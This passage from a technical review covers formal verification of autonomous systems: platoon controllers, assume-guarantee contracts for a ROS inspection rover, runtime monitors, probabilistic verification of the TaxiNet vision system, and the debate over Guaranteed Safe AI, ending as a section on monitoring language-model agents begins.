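To fit the new controller into the existing proofs, the team made two simplified versions of it, one for Uppaal that leaves out space and one for AJPF that leaves out both space and time. With a leader and four vehicles, Uppaal verified that the system could not deadlock, that at least one execution completed a join and at least one a departure, and that the earlier time limits still held. The deadlock check addresses the problem of stuck executions, at least in the Uppaal model. The checks for possible joins and departures rule out a platoon that meets its time limits only because no vehicle ever joins or leaves.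 They do not show that every request succeeds, and not every request should, because the controller has to refuse when the road is not clear.

The agent exchanges the same sequences of signals with its surroundings as before, so the researchers did not run AJPF again, which saved a great deal of time. It is less clear that the old results apply to the new code. The article describes the code as unchanged in one place and as having "only minor changes" in another, and even a small change could introduce an error.

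### Connecting the models automatically

An automatic translation from the agent's code to the timed model would remove one source of error. Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2018), in *Two-stage agent program verification*, extended AJPF to export its model of an agent program to other model checkers. They demonstrated this with SPIN, which checks LTL properties, and PRISM, which handles probabilities. Neither export includes the timing that a Uppaal model needs, such as how long a lane change takes, so engineers still have to supply it.

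Other researchers use the two tools without joining the results. In *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021) studied a vehicle that follows three rules for road junctions from the UK Highway Code. They designed its behaviour as timed automata and checked 18 properties in Uppaal. They then wrote a Gwendolen agent based on the design and checked 12 more properties in AJPF. They matched the elements of the two models by hand, and the time limits in the design have no counterpart in the agent's code. For example, the vehicle in the Uppaal model waits a limited time before checking the junction again, but the AJPF proof does not guarantee that the programmed agent does the same. This loose coupling lets a developer reuse the design with a different programming language, but Alves and colleagues acknowledge that it gives up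 the possibility of verifying the whole system.

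## Contracts between the modules of a robot

The platoon theorem combined the results of two model checkers, but many modules of a robot suit neither tool. A route planner may need a proof that covers maps of any size, while testing may be the only option for a navigation library or a learned vision module. Assume-guarantee reasoning lets engineers verify each module by whatever method suits it, against a contract that states what the module assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. The engineers then deduce a property of the whole robot from the contracts alone.

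Luckcuck and colleagues developed a method of this kind for robots that use ROS. A ROS program consists of nodes, separate programs that exchange messages over named channels called topics. Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020) presented the method's first two rules, a chaining rule and a branching rule, in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*. The 2026 revision has four rules, a contract language and a tool that generates monitors.

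### Rules for joining contracts

Let A(i) be a module's assumption about its input i, and G(o) its guarantee about its output o. The contract means A(i) ⇒ ◇G(o): if the input satisfies the assumption, the module eventually produces an output that satisfies the guarantee. The simplest rule applies to modules in a line. For two modules it is:

A₁(i₁) ⇒ ◇G₁(o₁)

A₂(i₂) ⇒ ◇G₂(o₂)

o₁ = i₂

G₁(o₁) ⇒ A₂(i₂)

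────────────────

A₁(i₁) ⇒ ◇G₂(o₂)

The statement below the line follows from the four above it. The first two are that each module obeys its contract, and the third is that the first module's output is the second module's input. The fourth is that the first module's guarantee is enough to satisfy the second module's assumption. If all four hold, a valid input to the first module eventually leads to a correct output from the second. The same argument works for any number of modules connected in a chain.

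The branching rule covers a module that feeds several others. If its guarantee implies the assumption of every receiver, each receiver's guarantee will eventually hold. The merging rule covers a module with several sources, whose guarantees together must imply its assumption. This rule needs an extra condition, because two things that each eventually happen may not happen at the same time. For example, a position report could be out of date by the time a radiation reading arrives. Luckcuck and colleagues assume that outputs persist once a module has produced them, and leave the user to check this.

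A fourth rule, for loops, follows from the other three, but the contracts themselves must not depend on each other in a circle. Suppose a planner guarantees a good route if the map is correct, and a mapper guarantees a correct map if the route is good. Both could satisfy their contracts and still produce a bad route and an incorrect map.

### The contracts of an inspection rover

The main case study is a simulated Jackal rover that inspects 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store. Waypoint 0 is the door. The team took an existing simulation and added a Gwendolen agent that decides where the rover goes next. They then reduced the graph of ROS nodes to four modules by merging related nodes and leaving out others.

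| Module | Assumption | Guarantee | Verification method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | None | It outputs exactly one estimated position | Code review |
| Navigation | There is exactly one estimated position | It reports arrival at a point exactly when the agent has sent the rover there and the estimated position is there | 47 simulated journeys |
| Radiation sensor | The reading is not negative | After a command to inspect a waypoint, it marks the waypoint as inspected and reports green below 120, orange from 120 to just under 250, and red from 250 | Proof by hand |
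| Agent | The radiation status is green, orange or red | Three guarantees (below) | Model checking with AJPF |

The agent guarantees the following:

1. If the rover is at waypoint i, has inspected it and the status is green, the agent sends it to waypoint i + 1, or to the door if there is no next waypoint.
2. If the rover is at waypoint i and has not inspected it, the agent tells it to inspect.
3. If the status is orange or red, or no waypoints remain, the agent sends the rover to the door.

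The second and third guarantees conflict. If the status is already red when the rover reaches a new waypoint, the second requires an inspection and the third requires the rover to leave, but the agent can issue only one command. The third guarantee also makes the rover leave at orange, while the mission requirements let it skip inspections only when the radiation is high ("red"). The composition rules do not catch such errors because they only compare one module's guarantees with another module's assumptions.

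### Four ways to check a module

The simulated sensors have no noise, so testing the localization module in simulation would have shown little. The researchers read the code instead and found that the module's message format can hold only one position. This satisfies the contract, but the contract doesn't require the position to be correct. They suggest that satisfying a regulator might require testing the module on a physical robot.

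For navigation, they sent the rover to 47 random points and used its true position in the simulator to measure how far from each point it stopped. The distance averaged 21.4 centimetres and ranged from 8 to 43 centimetres. They had configured the navigation software with a tolerance of 25 centimetres, and concluded that the module meets its contract. The average is within the tolerance but the worst run is not, even if the tolerance applies to each coordinate separately, which would allow about 35 centimetres diagonally. The reported standard deviation of 4 millimetres must be a mistake, because 47 results with that average and range have a standard deviation of at least 3.7 centimetres.

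The researchers modelled the radiation sensor as a short program with two comparisons, and proved its guarantees by hand in Hoare logic. In this logic, the statement

{reading < 120} P {output = green}

means that if the reading is below 120 before program P runs, the output is green when P finishes. The proof goes through each branch of the program in turn. The full proofs in the appendix still use thresholds of 10 and 20, but the same steps work for 120 and 250. They apply to the model of the sensor software, so someone would still have to check that the real code does the same.

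### The skipped waypoint

To check the agent, the team had to translate its contract into AJPF's property language. This language has no way to write "for all waypoints" and does not handle decimal coordinates well. The researchers therefore wrote a separate property for each waypoint and replaced the coordinates with beliefs. The rover counts as having arrived at waypoint i if the agent believes that it was going to i and that the navigation software has reported success. With arrived(i) as a shorthand for this, their first translation of the second guarantee was:

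□(arrived(i) ∧ no_danger → ◇A inspect)

Here no_danger means that the agent does not believe the status is orange or red and is not already heading for the door. The formula A inspect is true when the agent's last action was `inspect`.

The problem is that the `inspect` action in the program does not name a waypoint. Suppose the rover arrives at waypoint 4, leaves without inspecting it, and then inspects waypoint 5. The inspection at waypoint 5 makes ◇A inspect true for waypoint 4 as well, so AJPF would accept a program that skips waypoint 4. The team therefore also checked a version that uses the belief the agent records after each inspection:

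□(arrived(i) ∧ no_danger → ◇B inspected(i))

An inspection of waypoint 5 cannot satisfy this property for waypoint 4. (The article prints the belief without the waypoint's number, but its explanation makes clear that the number was intended.) The new version shares a weakness with the safety supervisor's belief `stopped`. The agent adds `inspected(4)` directly after issuing the command, whether or not the sensor has taken a reading, so the sensor's contract has to cover the reading itself. The first translation would have worked if the action had included the waypoint's number, as the command in the contract does.

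The contract's second guarantee does not include the condition no_danger. Adding it removes the conflict with the third guarantee, but also means AJPF verified a weaker statement than the one in the contract.

Contracts also allow a developer to replace a module without repeating the proofs of the others. To demonstrate this, Luckcuck and colleagues wrote a second version of the agent in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier. A programmer would still have to rewrite that version by hand as a ROS node. The translation from the contract to Dafny lost a detail too. The contract requires the agent to send the rover to the next waypoint, but the Dafny version only requires a command to move to some waypoint.

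### A property of the whole rover

Luckcuck and colleagues use the merging rule to derive one system property in full. The agent (A) gets its inputs from navigation (N) and the radiation sensor (R).

1. To apply the rule, they must show that the guarantees of the two sources imply the agent's assumption, or G_N ∧ G_R ⇒ A_A.
2. The agent assumes only that the status is green, orange or red. The contracts define the status as one of these three values, so the implication is true.
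3. The rule then gives A_N ∧ A_R ⇒ ◇G_A.

With r for the radiation reading, the result is:

(there is exactly one estimated position) ∧ (0 ≤ r) ⇒ ◇G_A

If the rover has a single position estimate and the radiation reading is valid, the agent's guarantees will eventually hold. The localization module's contract ensures the first condition, so the only remaining assumption is that the sensor hardware gives a valid reading. The agent's commands also go back to navigation and the sensor, but neither module's assumption refers to them, so the contracts are not circular.

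The derivation shows that these modules fit together, but it does not establish the mission requirement that the rover eventually inspects every waypoint or ends the mission because of radiation. Navigation's contract guarantees that arrivals are reported correctly, but no contract guarantees that the rover arrives anywhere. A rover with jammed wheels could stay at the door forever without violating any contract. The AJPF properties for the first two guarantees do not rule this out, because they apply only after an arrival.

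### Turning contracts into monitors

Since tests and code reviews can miss faults, the team also monitors the contracts while the rover is running. They write the contracts in the ROS Contract Language (RCL). Each contract lists a module's inputs, outputs, assumptions and guarantees, and the topics that carry the data. The assumptions and guarantees are written in a plain-text form of first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists".

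The tool Vanda reads the contract, extracts the topics and guarantees, and translates the guarantees into the Runtime Monitoring Language, whose operators resemble those of trace expressions. An existing framework, ROSMonitoring, then generates a monitor for each contract as an additional ROS node. The monitor passes the messages it receives to a separate program, the oracle, which returns the verdict.

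Because a ⇒ b is equivalent to "not a, or b", the agent's second guarantee becomes a condition that the oracle checks repeatedly: the rover is not at waypoint i, it has already inspected waypoint i, or the command is to inspect waypoint i. This condition omits the contract's "eventually", and the monitor reports nothing if messages stop arriving. The printed translation of the third guarantee leaves out the case where no waypoints remain, so the monitor checks less than the contract requires.

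Vanda translates only the guarantees into monitors. If one module feeds another, the composition rules already ensure that the receiver's assumption follows from the sender's guarantee, so checking both would be redundant. This argument does not cover assumptions about the physical world. Suppose a faulty radiation sensor reads −5. The sensor program reports green for anything below 120, so the agent treats the waypoint as safe. The guarantee covers only readings from 0 upwards, so its monitor detects no violation. A monitor for the assumption 0 ≤ r would detect the fault immediately. Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge that their monitors cannot distinguish a failure of the environment from a failure of the software, and propose monitoring assumptions in future work.

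The monitors also need the agent's beliefs, including which waypoint the rover has reached, but the agent does not normally publish these. The team therefore changed the implementation so that the agent publishes them on a topic. They then timed the rover's journey with and without monitors, averaging over 30 runs, and describe the overhead as negligible. In these runs the rover found dangerous radiation at waypoint 7 and returned to the door. Driving probably takes up most of such a journey, so the total time would hide small delays in individual messages.

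### Messages that arrive out of order

The rover's monitors only record violations, but ROSMonitoring can also enforce a property by routing messages through the monitor and dropping those that violate it. The version that Luckcuck and colleagues used handles topics but not services, in which one node sends a request to another and waits for the answer. Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues (2024) added services in *ROSMonitoring 2.0*. The monitor checks the request before passing it on and the response before returning it. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) extends the framework to actions, which ROS uses for long-running tasks.

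The 2024 version also handles messages that arrive in the wrong order. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues give the example of a drone whose battery publishes its charge on one topic while a supervisor publishes a status on another, which should be "critical" when the charge is below 30%. If the charge falls from 31% to 29% and the new status reaches the monitor before the new charge, the monitor would compare "critical" with 31% and report a false violation.

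To prevent this, the monitor keeps a queue for each topic. Once every queue contains at least one message, it releases the message with the earliest publication time. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues prove that this restores the original order, as long as the messages on each topic arrive in order. However, a topic with no messages waiting holds up all the others. If the monitor also filters messages, the system can deadlock, for example, when the monitor holds back a charge report until a status arrives, but the supervisor cannot send a status until it gets the charge report.

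### Recharging versus never running out

Contracts can support stronger conclusions with a different method of proof. In *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues (2021) studied a rover that visits hot spots on a grid and recharges when necessary. They began by writing down the system requirements, including that the battery charge always stays above zero, and designed the rover in Simulink, a graphical modelling tool. They then used the model checker Kind2 to try to derive these requirements from the modules' contracts.

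Kind2 took less than 20 seconds to check the battery requirement and needed the contracts of only two modules, the battery monitor and the hardware interface. The interface requests a recharge whenever the remaining charge is too low for the robot to reach the next goal and then the charger.

Luckcuck and colleagues later applied their rules to the same rover. They could derive that the rover recharges fully when it needs to, but not that the battery never runs out. They describe these properties as "fairly closely related" and say they differ because the engineer in the Simulink study states the system property first and the tool tries to prove it, whereas the composition rules derive whatever follows from the contracts. Using the composition rules could therefore reveal properties that nobody had thought to check.

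The rules can only conclude that some guarantee will eventually hold, so they cannot prove that a property holds at every moment, such as "the charge is always above zero". A rover far from its charger needs that property to hold until it gets back.

Dennis describes another set of rules for a search-and-rescue rover. Each contract also lists the variables that the module may change, and any statement that does not involve those variables stays true while the module works. This replaces part of the assumption that Luckcuck and colleagues have to make about outputs persisting. From these contracts, Dennis and colleagues derived that if every available route is too long for the battery, the rover will eventually have a plan that leads to the charger, unless no route there exists. Dennis acknowledges that the contract for the agent that chooses the goals covers all positions, but AJPF checked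 that agent only for specific ones.

In the Simulink study, Kind2 took minutes to prove that the rover visits every reachable hot spot on a 3 × 3 grid and hours on a 4 × 4 grid, and it did not finish on larger grids even after several days. Bourbouh and colleagues could not prove that the rover avoids collisions, because they had no model of the vision module. They did use Event-B, a method based on proof instead of exhaustive search, to prove that planned routes contain no known obstacles on a grid of any size. This proof applies to an abstract planner, not to the Simulink model.

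They connected the results with an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each claim. They had to check partly by hand that the models in the different tools described the same rover. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes software that regenerates such an argument when the verification results change. This would keep the argument up to date but would not show that the models are consistent with each other.

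### Calculating with contracts

In the chaining rule, the first module's guarantee must already imply the second module's assumption. If it doesn't, the engineer has to rewrite a contract. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, present a tool that can work out what is missing. One of their examples has two components in a line:

- The first assumes that its input i is at most 2, and guarantees that its output o is at most i.
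- The second assumes that o is at most 1, and guarantees that its output o′ is at most o.

The chaining rule does not apply, because the first component may output 2. Pacti calculates that the combination works if i is at most 1, and that o′ is then at most i. This new contract includes only the inputs and outputs of the whole system, so an engineer can use it without knowing the system's internal details.

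Pacti can also calculate the contract of a missing component, using an operation called the quotient. Suppose the system must guarantee o′ ≤ 2i + 1 for inputs up to 1, and the engineer has a component that guarantees o ≤ 2i for inputs up to 2. The missing component must then accept any o up to 2 and guarantee o′ ≤ o + 1. Pacti can check whether one contract is stricter than another (refinement) and combine several contracts for the same component (merging). Incer and colleagues used the quotient to calculate how reliably a car's vision module must recognize pedestrians, given the contract of the car's controller.

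Pacti currently handles only linear inequalities. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that first-order logic can express all of Pacti's contracts and many others, including the agent's guarantees. But their rules have no refinement or quotient, and users have to apply them by hand.

### Which systems the method suits

Luckcuck and colleagues reviewed 56 published verifications of autonomous systems to see how widely their method could be used. They judged that it would apply to 20 of them, three of which involved ROS nodes. Another 20 concerned swarms or other distributed systems with an unspecified number of similar members, which the rules cannot describe. Four systems were single blocks with no separate modules. Nine were borderline because they involved fixed teams of robots or devices, each of which could count as a module. One was an analysis of a failed verification. These categories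 add up to 54, leaving two papers unexplained. The review shows only where the method might apply, since the researchers did not carry out the verifications.

The method sets no deadlines. The third guarantee of the inspection rover's agent requires a retreat from dangerous radiation, but the contract as a whole requires only that this happen eventually, so a rover that waited an hour would comply. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that developers could later replace "eventually" with precise time limits. Developers could then add up the limits for modules connected in a line. If a two-second module fed a three-second one, the two together would respond within five seconds.

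Luckcuck and colleagues' method allows engineers to leave nodes without a contract if they come from libraries that have proved reliable in most cases, such as the path-planning library move_base. In the case study, however, they kept move_base as part of the navigation module, and this module once stopped the robot 43 centimetres from its destination. If they had left move_base out, they would not have run the tests that revealed the error.

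A more serious problem is that the contracts have no formal link to the verification tools. The rules assume that every module obeys its contract, but people decide whether a test, a code review or a property in AJPF is close enough to the contract to show that it does. The skipped waypoint shows how easily a reasonable translation can fail to capture what the contract requires. Luckcuck and colleagues accept this risk because a formal link is often difficult or impossible to build, especially for modules that engineers can only test.

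The rules also give equal weight to all evidence that a module obeys its contract, whether it comes from a code review, 47 simulated journeys or an exhaustive search by a model checker. In the first version of the method, Cardoso and colleagues argued that proof is not automatically stronger than testing, because a proof usually concerns a simplified model while tests can run the real code. They recommended using several methods on each module where possible. It was an open question in 2020 how to calculate the resulting confidence in a whole robot, especially one with loops, and the 2026 revision still lists this as future work.

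## Learned perception and the physical world

The contract for the inspection rover's localization module requires exactly one position estimate, whether or not it is correct. A useful contract for a car's vision network would have to require correct output, for example that the network reports a pedestrian exactly when one is present. But nobody can define "a pedestrian is present" as a condition on the pixel values of an image. If developers had such a definition, they could run it instead of the network. Because they lack one, they train the network on labelled examples, without a formal specification.

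Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, name two further obstacles. Networks can have millions of parameters, and small changes in the surroundings can alter their output. Some tools can prove limited facts about a network, such as that slight changes to one particular image don't change its answer. But these tools handle only networks of modest size and cover only some possible inputs, and nobody knows how to use their results to show that the whole system is safe.

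A monitor that reads symbolic events such as `too_close` also depends on the system deriving those events correctly, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out.

### Replacing the camera and network with error rates

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. It uses a 360 × 200 pixel camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading angle relative to the line. A controller uses the two estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

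To check these requirements, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, removed the camera and network from the model and put a table of error rates in their place:

1. They divided the possible positions into five ranges and the headings into three.
2. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it gave each estimate for each true value.
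3. They turned the counts into probabilities and combined these with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's movement. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the current state determines the probability of each next state.
4. The model checker PRISM calculated the probability that the aircraft would eventually break a requirement.

These are the error rates for the heading:

| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
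|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The method needs no model of the camera and no access to the network's internals. The size of the table doesn't depend on the size of the network. PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds to analyze 30 steps.

The published model is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. With probability 0.266, wrong estimates make the controller turn right, which leaves the aircraft to the right of the line and heading right. From there, the controller turns right again with probability 0.037, and the aircraft's heading exceeds 35 degrees. The probability of both turns is 0.266 × 0.037, or 0.0098. The same mistake to the left is far less likely, so the probability of turning too far within two steps is about 1%.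 That would be unacceptable for an airliner, but the network is experimental and the model of the aircraft is crude.

The researchers also tested a guard that looks for patterns of neuron activity associated with large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after a set number of consecutive failures it aborts. About 82% of the images passed. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly on 76% of these, compared with 70% of all images, and the calculated risk of breaking a requirement fell.

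Because error rates measured on a sample are uncertain, Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the results. This was much slower, and they could not get beyond four steps within two hours. The intervals account for the limited number of images, but not for the possibility that the images are unrepresentative. The analysis also assumes that conditions in operation match those in the data set and never change.

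### Errors that depend on conditions

The Markov chain draws each error independently of the previous one. In reality, errors often persist, because the light, the weather and the scene barely change between frames. Suppose a vision network misses a pedestrian in 2% of frames, and a car brakes too late if the network misses three frames in a row. The probability of three misses in any given three frames depends heavily on how the errors are related:

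| Relation between errors | Probability of three misses |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.02³ = 0.000008 |
| All in the dark, which makes up a fifth of the frames, with a 10% miss rate there | 0.2 × 0.1³ = 0.0002 |
| After a miss, the network misses the next frame half the time | 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.005 |
| Fully correlated | 0.02 |

The overall miss rate is 2% in every row, so an engineer who measures only that rate cannot tell whether the risk is 1 in 125,000 or 1 in 50. TaxiNet's guard has the same weakness. In the model, each new image has an independent 18% chance of failing the check, so three failures in a row are unlikely (about 0.6%). But in fog, the second image would probably fail for the same reason as the first.

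Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided TaxiNet's images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They then built a separate Markov chain for each group and calculated the risk of straying too far from the centre line over 40 steps, for an aircraft with at least a 90% probability of starting on the line and heading straight.

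| Lighting | Worst-case probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Chosen at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the result of the earlier method, which pooled all the images. According to the more detailed model, this result is ten times too high for a bright day and just over half the true figure for a dark one.

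If nobody knows in advance how the lighting will change, a proof rule still gives an upper limit on the risk of error. Suppose every stretch of taxiing, bright or dark, has an error probability of at most ε when the aircraft starts within some set of positions. If every error-free stretch also ends within that set, the risk over k stretches in any order is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For ε = 1% and ten stretches, this is 9.6%. An expert must still list the relevant environmental conditions and collect images for each, and the model again treats errors within each condition as independent.

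An aircraft may also go somewhere that nobody collected data for. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) replaces each error rate with an interval and calculates the worst case over all rates in the intervals. The method then uses data from the new environment to estimate how likely it is that the error rates there fall within the same intervals. The guarantee therefore has two levels, for example 70% confidence that the system is safe with a probability of at least 95%. Wider intervals raise the confidence but lower the guaranteed probability of safety.

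They tested this on a simulated agent that has to reach a waypoint using noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. The confidence was between 65% and 78% for four data sets from the original environment and zero for ten from altered ones. These were easy cases, because the agent always succeeded in the original environment but at best about half the time in the altered ones, and the researchers excluded milder changes because they could not classify them conclusively. The reported confidence is also a median over all the system's states, so the intervals may fit up to half of the states less well.

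*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) models less of the perception system. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives error bounds from sample data, to bound how far the perception system's estimate can be from the true state. The bounds vary by state, and the safety analysis needs only these bounds.

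### Finding out what the network has to get right

An analysis based on error rates gives a probability of failure. Păsăreanu and colleagues wanted a guarantee without probabilities, so in the assumption study they asked which of TaxiNet's estimates would keep the aircraft safe. They modelled only the controller and the aircraft's movement, and let the estimates take any value. An algorithm marks the states in which the aircraft has broken a requirement, then works backwards to find the estimates that lead to those states.

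Excluding these estimates leaves the weakest assumption, which permits every sequence of estimates that keeps the aircraft safe. The system is safe with a given camera and network exactly when they satisfy this assumption. The assumption therefore serves as the missing contract, and it refers only to positions and headings, so it can be written without describing pixels.

The assumption often allows wrong estimates. For example, the aircraft may be between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the line and heading 12 to 35 degrees further right. In the coarsest version of the model, with three positions and three headings, TaxiNet can give nine estimates. Three of them make the controller turn left, which is the only safe command. One of these three wrongly places the aircraft near the centre line and another wrongly reports that it is heading straight, but the assumption allows both. Developers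 can use such rules to test a network on individual images, and the study's industrial partner was using them to help work out requirements.

The coarsest model has 99 states, and the version of its assumption that refers only to estimates has 7 states. With 303 possible estimates, the model has 92,709 states, the assumption has 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds.

Nobody can prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption, because that would require a model of the camera and everything it might see. The researchers therefore propose using a monitor to check the assumption at runtime. The aircraft's true position is not available during taxiing, so they calculated the version of the assumption that uses only estimates.

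This monitor can work without the true position because each command in the model has exactly one possible result. The monitor's seven states correspond to the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach. In effect, the monitor uses the aircraft's starting point and the commands since then to calculate where it must be. On a real taxiway, a gust of wind or a slippery patch would make this calculation wrong, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

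The researchers also used TaxiNet's measured error rates to calculate the probability that the monitor would intervene. This probability approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The system aborts whenever the monitor intervenes, so it needs a safe fallback, as in the Simplex architecture.

### Learned models of the camera

A third approach keeps the perception network and replaces only the camera. A second neural network, much smaller than a realistic image generator, produces the image the camera would capture from each position. A verifier can then analyze the whole loop of image, perception, control and movement.

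In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) studied a car that must stop before hitting a stationary obstacle. The car receives 32 × 32 pixel images and adjusts its brakes 20 times a second. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For each cell, their procedure first searches for a crash by trying many starting states and images. If it finds none, it tries to prove that no image the image generator can produce leads to a crash.

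| Images | Image generator | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | Computing time (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | From an earlier study | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | New | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The best previous method had left 3,868 greyscale cells undecided. Nearly all of the undecided colour cells were ones the researchers had not yet analyzed. A cell counts as unsafe if even one starting state in it leads to a crash, so some states in an unsafe cell may be safe.

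In the earlier generator, random numbers with no physical meaning determine how images of the same position differ. The new one uses physical quantities such as the lighting, each with a fixed range, so engineers can say which conditions a proof covers. The proof allows any combination of these conditions at every step, without assigning them probabilities. It therefore covers a long run of bad frames, to which the Markov chains assign a probability near zero. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a simpler generator that produces exactly one image for each state. This makes verification easier, but Akinwande and colleagues object that such generators leave out the variation that makes vision hard to verify.

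The proofs apply to the generator, and no formal guarantee connects it to the camera. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generator on images from a driving simulator. It reproduced unseen images more accurately than earlier generators, but a generator with high average accuracy can still make an error that matters, such as blurring an obstacle in an otherwise accurate image of a road. Yu (2026) similarly warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned world models, that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer safety. For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the original perception network with a type that is easier to verify.

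### Comparing proofs, simulations and experiments

All these methods depend on models that may be wrong. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, propose checking the same requirement in several ways and using disagreements to find mistakes. They combine three methods:

| Method | What it examines | Form of the requirement | Main weakness |
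|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Every execution of a simplified model | Logical formula | Leaves out physical detail |
| Simulation | Many runs of the real code in a simulated world | Automatic check in the simulator | Covers only a sample of cases |
| Physical experiment | A few runs of the real robot | Written text | Slow, expensive and limited by safety |

Suppose the model checker proves that a robot always lets go of an object when a person takes hold of it, but in the laboratory the robot sometimes holds on. The formal model may leave out a sensor fault, or the formula may not match the meaning of the written requirement. The experiment may also have been set up badly, so no method automatically overrides the others. The team corrects whatever was wrong and repeats the checks. In the platooning study, simulation similarly showed that there was no plan for a failed lane change.

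Webster and colleagues tried the approach on BERT 2, a robot that hands objects to a person. They considered this handover the most critical part of a joint manufacturing task, and they based the requirements on safety standards. For formal verification, they built a model by hand that included timing and probabilities, and checked it with PRISM. The simulation ran the robot's real code with a simulated co-worker, and the experiments took place at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The methods gave conflicting results at first, but the results agreed after several rounds of corrections to the models and requirements.

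Agreement between methods increases confidence most when they could have failed in different ways. A team that misunderstands a requirement may put the same mistake into the formula, the simulator and the laboratory test. People may also stop looking for errors once the results match.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

TaxiNet and the braking car perform narrow tasks. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues describe a family of approaches that would provide similar assurance for AI systems in general. A system of this kind comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components:

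- a **world model**, which describes how the system and its environment may behave;
- a **safety specification**, which states the property the system must satisfy;
- a **verifier**, which shows that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.

The water tank example in ModelPlex has all three: equations for the water level, a rule that the tank must not overflow, and a theorem prover. The dispute is about whether anyone can build an adequate world model for much more complicated tasks.

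Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that this is very unlikely. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive a proof. Even with such rules, a proof would require very accurate data about the initial state of the world. Dickson adds that engineers have understood these limits for decades.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds gives the example that scientists do not know what all human DNA does, and says a sufficiently detailed model would also require quantum chemistry. Hatfield-Dodds compares the demand for such a model to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

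*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies in part that the world model does not have to be complete, because how much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. Where feasible, the model should also be an over-approximation. For example, an engineer who does not know how slippery a road is can assume the worst plausible ice and prove that the car still stops.

This reply works only if someone can set a limit that reality will not exceed. Engineers can often do so for brakes or water tanks. For a new molecule's effects on the human body, the only safe limit may be one that allows almost any effect, and a model with that limit cannot prove the molecule harmless. Better theorem provers would not solve this problem, because they cannot supply the missing knowledge about the body. The TaxiNet results give some support to both sides. A change in lighting raised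 the calculated risk from 3% to 55%, even in a task with only two quantities to estimate, but once the researchers had identified lighting as a factor, they could include it in the model.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI agents should build the models themselves. An agent would learn a predictive model of its environment together with a symbolic version that a verifier can analyze. It could then detect and correct behaviour that departs from the specification. The paper cites methods that measure the error of such a symbolic version, but the combined system is still a research goal.

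The best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder in the United Kingdom. Dalrymple (2024), then the programme's director, set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI*. In the revised plan, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, the current director, Nora Ammann, describes the original aim as showing that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical safety guarantees.

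The emphasis has since changed. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the £59 million programme now aims to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical software, including software that controls physical equipment. ARIA's reason is that AI agents write software far faster than human engineers, while methods for checking that software have not kept up.

This is closer to what critics already accept. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to produce verified software, but does not think this can replace safety work on generally capable AI, partly because developers who gave it up could not compete. The objection about physics also matters less for software, because people have written down the rules it follows. The objection still applies when software controls a machine, because the proof then needs a model of the machine and its surroundings.

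## Monitoring the actions of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts by calling software tools in a loop. The model reads a task and a list of tools, then writes text. If the text contains a tool call (a structured request such as `refund(Ana, 40)`), other software runs the tool and adds the result to what the model reads next. The loop ends when the model writes an answer without a tool call.

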